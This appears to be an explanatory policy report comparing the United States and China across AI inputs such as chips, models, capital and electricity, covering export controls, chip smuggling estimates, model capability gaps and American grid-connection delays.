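# AI power with a split lead: the United States and China ahead in different inputs

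## What are the inputs to AI power, and why compare two countries on each of them?

AI power loosely means a country's ability to build advanced artificial intelligence and use it in its economy, laboratories or armed forces. The United States and China have far more of it than any other country, but they lead in different areas. The United States is ahead in AI chips, the most capable models and the capital that pays for both, while China is ahead in new electricity supply, manufacturing, and the number of working robots and engineers.

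American officials mostly talk about AI as a single race with one leader. *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), a podcast from the Washington think tank Brookings, opens with clips of President Trump saying that the United States leads China "by a lot" and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saying that China is trailing substantially. The guests, China technology specialist Kyle Chan and former White House official R. David Edelman, both answered that the word "race" oversimplifies the situation, though Edelman acknowledged that some people on each side do see one. Whether the guests are right depends a good deal on which inputs are counted.

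### Seven inputs

An input is something a country needs in order to build AI or put it to use. Seven of them carry most of the comparison between the two countries:

- Chips, meaning AI chips: processors designed for the calculations that AI models need, such as the graphics processing units (GPUs) of the American company Nvidia or the Ascend series of China's Huawei.
- Models, the trained systems that write, reason, code or steer a machine.
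- Capital, which pays for everything else on the list, usually years before any customer does.
- Electricity, counting the grid as well as the power stations.
- Manufacturing, from refined metals, magnets and batteries up to finished machines.
- Robots at work in factories, warehouses and streets.
- Engineers, a word that covers several quite different jobs.

Models differ from the other inputs because they are also a product of them. Building a model takes chips, power, money and people, but the finished model is then an input to other work, such as a drug company's research, a factory's robots or the training of another model. A lead in models is therefore partly a separate advantage and partly a result of leads in the other inputs, so adding up all seven inputs risks counting some of the American advantage twice.

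Other analysts divide the inputs differently. ARI's *The Weakest Link*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, lists compute, energy, data and talent. Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a study for the research firm Rhodium Group, count eight layers, from raw materials to apps. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) has seven dimensions, including government policy and military use. Goujon and colleagues complain that Washington usually looks only at chips, models and apps, which favors the United States because those are its strengths. A list with enough factory goods will likewise favor China, so counting the inputs each country leads in is a poor way to judge which is ahead overall.

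Data is the most obvious omission from the seven inputs. ARI thinks China has an edge in data because it has looser laws, wide surveillance and easier access to foreign websites than foreigners have to Chinese ones, while American platforms collect data from users in nearly every country. ARI also concedes that reliable information about China is scarce. The data that bears most directly on the split between the two countries is the records that working robots produce, which this report covers along with the robots.

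### From a power station to a factory robot

It helps to follow one chain from end to end.

The first input is electricity, which reaches a data centre by a line from a power station, perhaps a gas turbine or a nuclear reactor. An AI data centre holds thousands of chips wired together and needs electricity around the clock to run and cool them. In the United States, new power sources have to wait in a long queue to connect to the grid. Edelman remarks on the Brookings podcast that people now describe a data centre by the power it draws instead of the number of chips inside. This stage also requires manufacturing, to build the turbines and grid equipment, and capital, because the owner pays for the data centre long before it earns anything.

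The next input is chips. Nvidia designs its H200, one of its stronger AI chips, in the United States, but TSMC makes it in Taiwan, and the most advanced chipmaking depends on lithography machines that only the Netherlands can produce. The American lead in chips is therefore shared by a group of countries. Goujon and colleagues treat it that way by comparing China with a bloc they call the G7+, which includes the United States and partners such as Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

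Compute is the computing capacity available for training and running AI models. It comes from chips that have power, cooling and a network between them, so chips in storage provide none. Many writers use "compute" for the chips themselves, which is often harmless. The distinction now matters in practice because a large stock of Nvidia chips has been sitting in Hong Kong, and Beijing has not yet let it into mainland China.

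Then the developer trains a model. A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and training adjusts them until the model does its job well. ARI describes three stages. In pretraining, the model works through trillions of fragments of raw text and picks up general knowledge. Fine-tuning teaches it to follow instructions, using a much smaller set of chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. Training depends throughout on engineers with different skills. Research scientists come up with the methods, research engineers build the software to test them, and data centre engineers keep a huge computing system running as parts of it fail. A country can have many software engineers and still be short of the few hundred people who have trained a model at the largest scale.

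A frontier model is one that is among the most capable in existence at the time. Its developer has to decide whether to keep the weights private or publish them. Customers use a closed model by sending questions to the developer's computers. An open-weight model has public weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify it. Edelman compares a closed model to a restaurant and an open one to a recipe, though developers of open-weight models often keep their training data private. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba publish weights, while the leading American laboratories mostly sell access. This difference affects how much a lead in models is worth, because a developer can cut off a customer's access but can't take back weights that others have copied.

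Running a trained model, called inference, also needs compute, and an AI agent that works on a task for hours needs a lot of it. So chips and electricity are inputs both to making a model and to every use of it.

A robot on a factory floor is at the far end of the chain. The model lets it recognise parts, plan movements or follow a spoken instruction. The rest of the robot is sensors, motors, joints, magnets and batteries, and here the advantage shifts to China. Chan says China has the world's largest supply chain for robot parts and the largest manufacturing industry in which to use the robots. He adds that working robots collect data, which their makers use to train the next version. Money also flows back along the chain when customers pay and investors decide that the next data centre is worth building.

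If the model had gone into a bank's software instead, manufacturing would have played little part after the data centre, and the United States would have looked stronger at the last step because it has the deeper market for business software. How much weight to give each of these uses of AI is one of the main disagreements over which country is ahead.

### Why one number will not do

ARI gives the plainest reason for looking at each input separately: chips can't run without energy, models can't learn without data, and nobody can build the system without skilled people. This is the point of its title, that AI is only as strong as its weakest input. Taken literally, that claim fits a little awkwardly with ARI's advice that the United States should try to lead in every input. If the weakest input sets the limit, a country needs enough electricity for the chips it has, even if its rival has more.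 China uses roughly twice as much electricity as the United States, but that alone doesn't show whether either country has too little for its data centres.

The two countries may also have different goals. JPMorganChase describes the United States as betting that the most capable models will bring a lasting strategic advantage, and China as betting that wide adoption, at low cost and in physical machines, will count for more in the end. Chan says American laboratories are preoccupied with reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do basically any cognitive task a human can, whereas Chinese policy aims to spread useful AI through factories, hospitals and government offices. This is a generalisation, and Goujon and colleagues note that the founders of some Chinese laboratories, including Zhipu, have also committed themselves to AGI. Still, if the two governments have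 different goals, a single measure of AI power will implicitly use one side's goal as the standard for both.

The measurements are also poor. In *6 Graphs That Show Where the U.S. Leads China on AI* (Ostrovsky, 2026), AI policy researcher Lennart Heim says that the United States clearly leads on most metrics, but that "the best metrics are the numbers we don't have". Comparing each input separately at least lets readers see which comparisons rest on solid counts and which rest on guesswork.

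### What the United States has restricted since 2022

The United States has restricted China's access to one of these inputs, advanced AI chips, through export controls since October 2022. An export control is a rule that forbids the sale of a good abroad, or access to it there, or requires a licence for either. That month, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), announced licence requirements for sending China advanced AI chips or the equipment to make them. It gave military uses as the main reason. Nvidia responded with versions of its chips that fell just under the limits, and in 2023 the Bureau rewrote the limits to cover them. In 2024 it added more kinds of chipmaking tools and high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need alongside the processor, according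 to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 set out a worldwide licensing scheme, but the Trump administration declined to enforce it.

Policy has since moved both ways. In January 2026 the Bureau stopped presuming it would refuse licences for the H200 and began judging applications case by case. The government paired this with a 25% tariff, which Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) describes as arguably a fee for permission to sell. Some sales went through. Then in November Nvidia said it was no longer shipping these chips and gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). In the same week a new rule closed much of another route, renting chips abroad. Exporters now need a licence if they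 know the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides significant compute to companies headquartered in China, according to a law firm's alert, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Sales to five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, now generally need licences too. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the Commerce Secretary saw a higher than normal risk of chips being diverted from those countries.

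### The race with one measure

A simplified case helps explain the thinking behind the controls. Suppose AI power were a single number, such as compute, and each government cared only about the gap between its own number and its rival's. The leader can then gain from an agreement to freeze both countries at their current levels, because that would make a temporary lead permanent. The country behind has reason to refuse, since it would lose its chance to catch up. Other terms do not help much. Cutting both by the same fraction would leave the ratio between them unchanged. The country behind would welcome a common ceiling below the leader's current level, but the leader would reject it.

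Whether a government wants a freeze depends more on how it expects the gap to change than on the gap today. A leader that expects to pull further ahead doesn't want a freeze, and a laggard that expects to fall further behind should welcome one. But if the two governments share a forecast and care only about the gap on a single measure, whatever one gains from a freeze the other loses. An agreement therefore requires at least one of these assumptions to be false. Each government may privately expect to lose ground. Both may fear something worse than coming second, such as a disaster with a system that neither can control. Or the gap may need to be measured in more than one way.

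American policy is often written as though there were only one lead. The Congressional Research Service says the chip export controls are meant to keep the US lead while slowing China's development. Even the rule that loosened limits on H200 sales, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), includes conditions meant to keep China's advanced computing capabilities from exceeding America's. This is roughly how a leader acts when it cannot get a freeze by agreement and tries to impose one instead. Chan thinks that the controls slow Chinese laboratories in the near term but have also pushed China to build its own chip industry. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* agrees on the second effect.

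The split lead complicates this picture, first because it is unclear which country is behind. If chips are the scarce input and nothing can replace them, China's electricity and factories do little for it until it gets more chips, so China is behind. Ostrovsky describes the present this way, but warns that China's ready supply of power could become critical if it gets the chips. If the contest is instead about putting AI to use in physical work, the United States may be behind, and a freeze on frontier models might set China back less than the simple picture implies.

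The other question is whether the split gives each side something to sell. In a race with one measure, the laggard has little to offer, but with several inputs, each country might have what the other is short of. Not every lead can be sold, though, since a country can export chips but not its power grid. The other side also has to want to buy, or at least to admit that it does. When Washington allowed H200 exports to China, Beijing restricted imports, even though Chinese companies were short of compute. The historian Chris Miller suggested to Ostrovsky that China has good reason to appear to be blocking the chips, partly to push its companies towards domestic ones and partly to make Washington think China doesn't need American chips.

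## How far ahead is the United States in chips, models and capital?

The United States has roughly seven times as much compute as China, according to outside estimates. It is also far ahead in private investment and AI revenue, though those totals leave out much of the Chinese state's spending on AI. Its lead in models is smaller, at about four to eight months by most recent measurements.

### Counting the chips

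Nobody publishes an inventory of the world's AI chips. Most of the usable estimates come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks what goes into AI development. Epoch counts chips of different strength in H100-equivalents, with one unit equal to the computing power of an Nvidia H100, a chip that first shipped in 2022. It converts other chips by dividing their top speed at 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's. Epoch warns that this ratio is an imperfect measure of real performance, which also depends on the workload.

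The four figures in the table are easy to confuse. They come from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), *Diversion and resale* (2026) and data on the largest cloud companies.

| Share of world AI compute | What it counts | How Epoch estimated it |
|---|---|---|
| 72% in the United States, about 10% in China | Compute since 2022, by the country where the chips ended up, including chips China made itself | Customs records and data on domestic production |
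| Just over 5% owned by Chinese companies | Chips that mainland Chinese customers had bought by the end of 2025, without smuggled ones | Chipmakers' sales, divided among buyers using company accounts and analysts' estimates |
| About 3% smuggled into China | Chips that reached China by the end of 2025 in breach of US export controls | Indictments and press investigations, scaled up for undetected cases |
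| 71% owned by five American companies | Chips belonging to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at the end of 2025, in any country | Chipmakers' sales, divided among buyers |

The figures for China are fairly consistent. Epoch AI estimates that Google holds around 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total, which puts that total at about 20 million at the end of 2025. China's share before counting smuggled chips, just over 5%, is therefore a little more than one million. Adding the median smuggling estimate of 660,000 brings China to about 1.8 million, or 9% of the world total, with smuggled chips making up about a third of its stock.

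The customs figure of 10% needn't match this exactly, because it runs into 2026 and counts chips by location rather than ownership. It probably also includes some smuggled chips. According to Epoch AI, Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI alone was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. So one American laboratory had about as much compute as all of China, where many companies share it. But the Chinese figures exclude chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres, a practice that the November 2026 rule is meant to stop. Chinese laboratories have therefore had more compute than these totals, though it's hard to say how much more.

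The smuggling estimate is the least reliable of the four. Epoch AI combined the results of two methods to produce it. One starts from chips that allegedly went missing on their way to legitimate buyers. Public allegations add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, about 90% of them from two cases, which involve employees of the American server maker Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed. Courts have yet to rule on many of the allegations. Epoch then assumes that about a quarter of such diversion is discovered, with a range of 10% to 80%. It based that rate partly on tax evasion and corporate fraud. This gives a median of 530,000.

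The other approach estimates sales inside China, where selling these chips is legal and dealers advertise for customers. Epoch multiplies the likely number of dealers by the number of chips each sells in a year and gets 700,000. Combining the two estimates gives 660,000, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the top of that range, smuggled chips would make up most of China's compute.

An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk had earlier estimated 452,000. That figure adds less support than an independent estimate would, because both estimates borrow from the same 2024 work by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

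### Why China makes so few of its own

These estimates all cover the chips each country already has. But the computing power of newly sold AI chips is doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, so how much each country can add per year soon matters more.

Huawei is China's main producer of AI chips. In a September 2026 analysis, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker. Measured in H100-equivalents, its output is about 880,000 and Nvidia's is 23 million. Huawei's output is therefore less than 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the top of Epoch's uncertainty range.

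Comparing Huawei with Nvidia leaves out other chipmakers in both countries. Cambricon, Alibaba and other Chinese companies make AI chips, but the United States also has other large producers. Broadcom supplies Google's in-house chips, and in the third quarter of 2026 it shipped enough of them to equal 2 million H100s, more than twice what Huawei is expected to make in the whole year.

One reason for the gap is the manufacturing process, which determines how many transistors fit on a piece of silicon. Huawei depends on SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, whose best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. TSMC's process for Nvidia's Rubin generation fits about 224 million.

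SMIC can't easily close that gap because export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuit patterns, out of China. It can use older machines to print finer patterns by exposing the same layer several times, but this is slower, more expensive and more error-prone. Epoch doesn't expect China to produce its own advanced machines until after 2030.

Huawei could make up for low transistor density by using larger pieces of silicon, but larger pieces are more likely to contain a defect. In Epoch's example, if 70% of Huawei's 137-square-millimetre phone chips work, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre AI chips would work at the same defect density. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, thinks poor yields are why SMIC has given Huawei's AI chips a fairly small share of its capacity, since phone chips make better business sense, but it says this could change quickly.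 The two main pieces of silicon in Huawei's 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, are smaller than those in the previous model, and Epoch thinks yield is the likely reason.

For now, though, memory is holding Huawei back more than transistors are. AI chips spend much of their time moving data, so the best ones have high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made by stacking memory chips. South Korean companies made most of the HBM Huawei has used. By Epoch AI's count, Chinese firms bought about 13 million stacks in the months before US controls on HBM took effect, and Huawei will use up its share during 2026.

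In Epoch's breakdown of Huawei's 2026 production, only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips use Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Another 510,000 use foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smugglers brought in. The remaining 750,000 use a slower kind of memory, which is adequate when a model processes a prompt but slows it down when it generates the answer.

### What better Chinese memory would change

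If Huawei has to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM) alone, Epoch expects it to produce about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, slightly more than it makes now. Its output as a share of Nvidia's would fall to around 1%, because its stockpile of foreign HBM would be gone and Nvidia's output would have grown to nearly 100 million.

This forecast already assumes that Chinese memory improves fast. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, was starting about 5,000 wafers of HBM a month at the end of 2025, and Epoch's model puts it at 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei can get from Chinese suppliers, and its chips do 2.7 times as much computing per gigabyte, which together give it nearly 200 times as much computing power. By 2028 the memory gap shrinks to 11 times, but the gap in computing per gigabyte grows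 to 9 times, so Nvidia is still about 100 times ahead.

A recent order from DeepSeek suggests that Chinese memory production may be improving. Channel Insider's *DeepSeek Eyes 160,000 Huawei Chips for China AI Data Center* (2026) reports that the company plans to install at least 160,000 of the HBM version of Huawei's new chip in Inner Mongolia. Epoch expects Huawei to make only about 320,000 of that version in 2026, so DeepSeek would need about half of the year's supply. If Huawei delivers the chips soon and still has plenty for other customers, Epoch's memory estimate is probably too low.

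The forecast of a 1% share for Huawei in 2028 would have to be very wrong to change the general picture. In an optimistic case for 2030, with Chinese HBM production 18 times its level at the end of 2026, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei would produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, still less than a fifth of what it expects from Nvidia in 2028. Measured by memory bandwidth, Huawei's 2028 share rises to about 3%. Huawei might also keep using slower memory in some chips, which the 1% forecast leaves out.

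The Council on Foreign Relations claims that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 wouldn't bring it to half of Nvidia's. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch's estimate for 2026, which implies that a twenty-five-fold increase would match Nvidia's current output. The Council's claim is roughly right only if one counts just the Huawei chips that use Chinese high-bandwidth memory.

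Huawei's chips also get somewhat less done in practice than Nvidia's at the same rated speed, because Huawei's software is less mature, and they are less energy-efficient. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, it could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei engineers, and it went back to Nvidia.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the capacity of Huawei's own data centre at Horinger, also in Inner Mongolia, at 81,000 H100-equivalents of Chinese chips, and its cost at $6.4 billion. That is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch based its estimate on company disclosures, the chips Huawei had available and satellite images, in which vapour above the cooling towers or a blur on their fans suggests that a building is running. It projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents by early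 2028, more than four years after Huawei broke ground in October 2023. That would be about an eighth of Colossus 2's current capacity.

### Models: a gap of months

China's models are months rather than years behind American ones, even though it has a seventh of the compute. Evaluators usually measure the gap by taking a Chinese model's score and finding how much earlier an American model reached it. The result depends on the tests they choose, and it covers only models that people outside the company can test, so it leaves out anything either side is holding back.

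Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On that index, Chinese models have been seven months behind on average since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. Epoch AI also finds that the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average since January 2026. Open-weight and Chinese models are not quite the same group, but the strongest open-weight models of 2026, such as Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3, come from Chinese companies.

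CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, gives a larger estimate. It evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI also thinks the gap is widening. The Decoder, a technology news site, disputes this because the gap has stayed about the same on an independent index. It also suspects that CAISI has a political agenda. The eight-month estimate covers only one Chinese model, and stronger ones came out within three months.

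Kimi K3, released in July, seemed for a few days to have erased the US lead in AI models. In tests by the evaluator Arena, it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding, which means building the parts of a website that users see. It also ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in Arena's broader text ranking, at a 40% lower cost. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) based its headline on these results.

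A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and American government testers, showed a clear American lead. The testers asked models to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The best American models gained full control of the target in 20 of the 41 on average, and Kimi K3 in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models got past step 28. The testers had turned off the American models' safeguards, so the results measure what the models can do, not what an ordinary customer could get from them. By October, the best open-weight model, from Z.ai, was six to seven months behind in cyber skills, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

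Chinese models therefore seem to be four to eight months behind American ones on recent measurements, though they are close to level in some kinds of coding and further behind in hacking. Keeping up may be getting harder. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, predicts a gap of up to nine months as export controls and American efforts to prevent copying take effect.

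Other estimates of the American lead in models are much smaller. Stanford's AI Index puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence analysts put it at 6% in June, down from 9% a month earlier, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, gives about 3% in October.

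A small difference in these scores can reflect a large difference in ability, particularly when both models get most of a test right and differ only on the hardest questions. A gap of 3%, for example, would not reveal that one model could take over a browser in half of the attempts and the other in none. The lag in months is a better measure, but when progress speeds up, a constant six-month lag represents a larger gap in ability.

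### Why the gap is smaller in use

Most customers don't need the best model. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, told Axios that using a frontier model for everyday work was like "driving a Ferrari to Whole Foods", and that cheaper models can do many routine tasks at up to a fiftieth of the cost. A company can also adapt an open-weight model to its own work. So a firm often compares a recent Chinese model with the American one it is willing to pay for, which may be well behind the frontier.

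There is some evidence that customers are choosing cheap, open models. Wing's *China's Open-Weight Takeover* puts Chinese models at 56% to 61% of the traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models. Wing, a venture capital firm, concedes that OpenRouter is a small part of the market. Far more people use ChatGPT and similar apps directly, and OpenAI and Anthropic still collect most of the industry's revenue. A low price and openness make up for much less of a gap in ability when the model is used for cyberattacks or difficult research, where the best model can do things that the next one can't.

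### How much do Chinese laboratories copy?

American companies and officials say that part of China's progress comes from distilling American models. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model a great many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This can cost far less than working out how to produce such answers independently.

In July 2026, Anthropic argued that Chinese rivals were quickly closing the gap through unauthorised distillation, and called for tighter export controls (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes a Chinese campaign to extract American AI capabilities, alongside chip smuggling and the use of foreign hardware, to get around a large shortage of computing power. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot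 of distilling Anthropic's technology.

*America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), from Fudan University in Shanghai, argues that distillation is widely accepted in the industry and that American companies are recasting it as theft and a threat to national security. The point about the method is fair, since developers everywhere use it on their own models. But it doesn't answer the complaint that someone used another company's model without permission, or show how much difference the practice makes.

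According to The Decoder, Kimi K3's poor results in hacking support the American account. A model that had learned largely by imitation might well do better on everyday coding, where there are plenty of answers to copy, than on exploits, which American companies try to stop their models from writing. But the same pattern would appear if Moonshot had put its limited compute into the skills that customers pay for. To tell which explanation is right, someone would have to train the same model with and without the copied answers, and only the Chinese laboratories could do that.

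tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, built on domestic compute, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States. The second part includes distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and the help that Chinese engineers get from American models in their own work. A laboratory that gets much of its ability from American models can follow them closely but would have trouble overtaking them. The larger the part derived from the United States, the less we can infer from today's gap about how long the American lead would last if China lost these inputs or American laboratories slowed down.

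### Capital

American companies can spend much more on AI than Chinese ones. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI, and Anthropic was spending at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year by the third quarter. Alibaba, among the biggest AI spenders in China, plans to invest $53 billion over three years, according to Brookings, or about $18 billion a year. The comparison isn't exact, because OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their computers from cloud companies, while Alibaba is a cloud company and builds data centres for its customers as well as itself. If anything, the comparison understates the difference, since Alibaba's American equivalents are Google, Amazon and Microsoft.

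The United States leads by even more in private AI investment. Stanford's AI Index puts the totals at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to one, according to The Next Web. These totals are mostly money that investors put into AI companies, so they leave out what Google or Alibaba spends from its own profits.

Epoch AI (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had combined revenue of $105 billion a year by August 2026, measured at an annual rate, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. It estimates that China's six leading AI firms bring in about 10% as much from AI. Revenue is a poor guide to how much people use the models, because Chinese firms charge low prices and give away many of their models' weights. But revenue does help pay for new data centres, so the American firms have a large advantage in funding them.

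Some Chinese developers can still attract investors, though. Z.ai had revenue of $106 million in 2025, and its market value at times exceeded $127 billion in the summer of 2026, according to Fortune (2026). The shares then fell by 40% in two days when Moonshot released Kimi K3. A company valued that highly can raise a lot of money by selling new shares, but it can't legally spend the money on Nvidia's best chips.

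All of these totals miss most of what the Chinese state contributes. Public money reaches AI through government-backed investment funds, loans from state banks, local subsidies for land and electricity, and data centres built by state-owned telecoms companies. Much of it never appears in any budget as AI spending, so the total is hard to estimate. Chinese public funding would have to exceed $270 billion a year to close the gap in private investment, even without counting American public money.

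The compute figures offer a rough check on the effect of hidden state funding. Such funding may mean that the United States is less far ahead in capital than the investment totals imply, but any AI chips it paid for are already included in the estimate that about 10% of the world's AI compute is in China.

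## How far ahead is China in electricity, and does it matter for AI?

China uses about two and a half times as much electricity as the United States, and in 2025 it added about twelve times as much generating capacity. Slow grid connections and scarce equipment are delaying American data centres, but probably by months rather than years. China has far more power than its AI chips can use.

### Is it really ten to one?

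The common claim that China added about 540 gigawatts (GW) of generating capacity in 2025 and the United States about 54 is close to the official figures. China's National Energy Administration counted 543 GW, including 315 GW of solar and 119 GW of wind, according to The Star's *China added record wind and solar power in 2025, data shows* (2026). The US Energy Information Administration's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026) gives 53 GW.

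The two totals don't cover the same things, though. The American one includes 15 GW of batteries, which store electricity but don't generate it, while China reports storage separately, according to Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 5 February 2026* (2026). The American total also leaves out small solar installations, mostly on roofs, which China's includes. North American Clean Energy (2026) puts these at about 6 GW. With both corrections, the American total is about 44 GW, and China's is about twelve times as large.

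The year was also unusual in China, where developers rushed to finish solar projects before new rules made them sell their power at market prices (Caixin Global, 2026). New solar capacity then fell by 54% to 111 GW in the first nine months of 2026 (*China's solar installations fall 54% year on year despite September rebound*, 2026). China's total generating capacity still reached 4,160 GW by the end of October (Yicai, *国家能源局：截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量41.6亿千瓦 同比增长10.9%*, 2026), about 270 GW more than at the end of 2025. The industry's trade body expects a total of about 4,300 GW by the end of the year (Yicai Global, *China to Quicken Power Buildout in Second Half*, 2026), which would mean about 400 GW of additions in 2026.

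American developers planned to add a record 86 GW of capacity in 2026, including 24 GW of batteries. Such plans are often delayed, but if developers complete them all, the ratio will fall from about twelve to one to about six to one.

The gap in total electricity use is much smaller. China used 9,460 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) in the first eleven months of 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's power use sees steady growth in November* (2026), so its full-year total was probably a little over 10,000 TWh. The United States used about 4,000 TWh in 2023, judging by the figures in CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, and its use has grown only slowly since then.

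### What a gigawatt of solar is worth

Capacity is the most power a plant can produce at any moment. A one-gigawatt plant running at full output all year would generate 8.76 TWh, because a year has 8,760 hours. Solar panels generate far less per gigawatt of capacity because they produce nothing at night and little under heavy cloud. A coal or gas plant can run whenever it has fuel and there is demand for the power.

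In July 2026, China had about 1,285 GW each of solar and coal capacity. Solar supplied 13% of the electricity China used, according to Global Times' *China's installed solar power generating capacity surpasses coal power* (2026). Coal supplied 49.7% of output in the first half of the year, according to China's State Council (2026). So a gigawatt of coal capacity was generating nearly four times as much electricity as a gigawatt of solar.

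The same method gives a rough idea of what the capacity added in 2025 can produce in a year. China's wind and solar plants generated 1,250 TWh in the first half of 2026 (TechNode, 2026), which is about 15% of what they could have produced at full output. Its coal plants produced about 45% of their maximum. The table applies these rates to China's additions and uses the coal rate for gas, hydropower and nuclear too. The American rates are assumptions, typical for the country. American solar farms tend to be in sunnier places, so they generate more per gigawatt.

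| Added in 2025 | Capacity | Share of full output | Expected output per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| China: solar and wind | 434 GW | 15% | 570 TWh |
| China: coal and gas | 93 GW | 45% | 370 TWh |
| China: hydropower, nuclear and other | 16 GW | 45% | 60 TWh |
| United States: solar and wind | 40 GW | 25% | 90 TWh |
| United States: gas | 6 GW | 55% | 30 TWh |

China's new plants could therefore generate about 1,000 TWh a year, a quarter of the electricity the United States uses, and the new American plants about 120 TWh. That is a ratio of between eight and nine to one, somewhat smaller than the ratio in capacity. The Chinese total also assumes that the new coal plants run as often as the old ones, but many of them may instead replace generation from older plants.

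The 120 TWh would keep about 14 GW of data centres running around the clock. AI data centres worldwide had a capacity of about 30 GW at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, and perhaps 20 GW of that was in the United States. American AI data centres could need 100 GW by 2030, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026). For comparison, all of American industry used an average of 120 GW in 2025. Going from 20 to 100 GW in five years would require about 16 GW more each year, which new American plants couldn't supply at the 2025 pace even if nobody else used any of their output.

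### What holds up an American data centre

Connecting to the grid causes the longest delays. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) argues that the United States has the electricity for its data centres but struggles to deliver it. The typical new power plant waited less than 20 months for a connection in 2005 and 55 months in 2023.

Studies take up most of that time. The grid operator first simulates how the new plant would change power flows when demand is at its highest, and estimates the cost of any new lines or equipment. If the developer decides to go ahead, the operator works out the physical connection and gives a second estimate. Once the developer accepts it, the utility starts building. When a developer drops out, the operator may have to redo the studies for projects further back in the queue, because it had assumed that the departing project would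 pay for upgrades. One repeat study tripled the upgrade costs of a wind farm that was already operating.

Developers have withdrawn 72% of the connection requests they have made since 2000. Some had applied to connect the same project in several places to see which would be quickest. As waits get longer, developers have more reason to apply early and submit more requests, which makes the queue even longer.

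Data centres wait in a separate queue with the same problem. In October 2025, developers were seeking to connect data centres with a combined demand of 143.5 GW to the main Texas grid, whose record demand was 85.9 GW. Many of these data centres will never be built, so the queue is a poor forecast of demand. But the grid operator still has to study them, which slows down the serious projects.

A developer also needs equipment. Transformers, which convert electricity to a voltage a site can use, are in short supply, though China makes them too. Large gas plants, which also generate power from their exhaust heat, take 36 to 48 months from order to operation. Smaller turbines derived from jet engines take 18 to 24 months. GE Vernova, one of the three companies that make most of the world's gas turbines, has enough orders to keep it busy into 2028.

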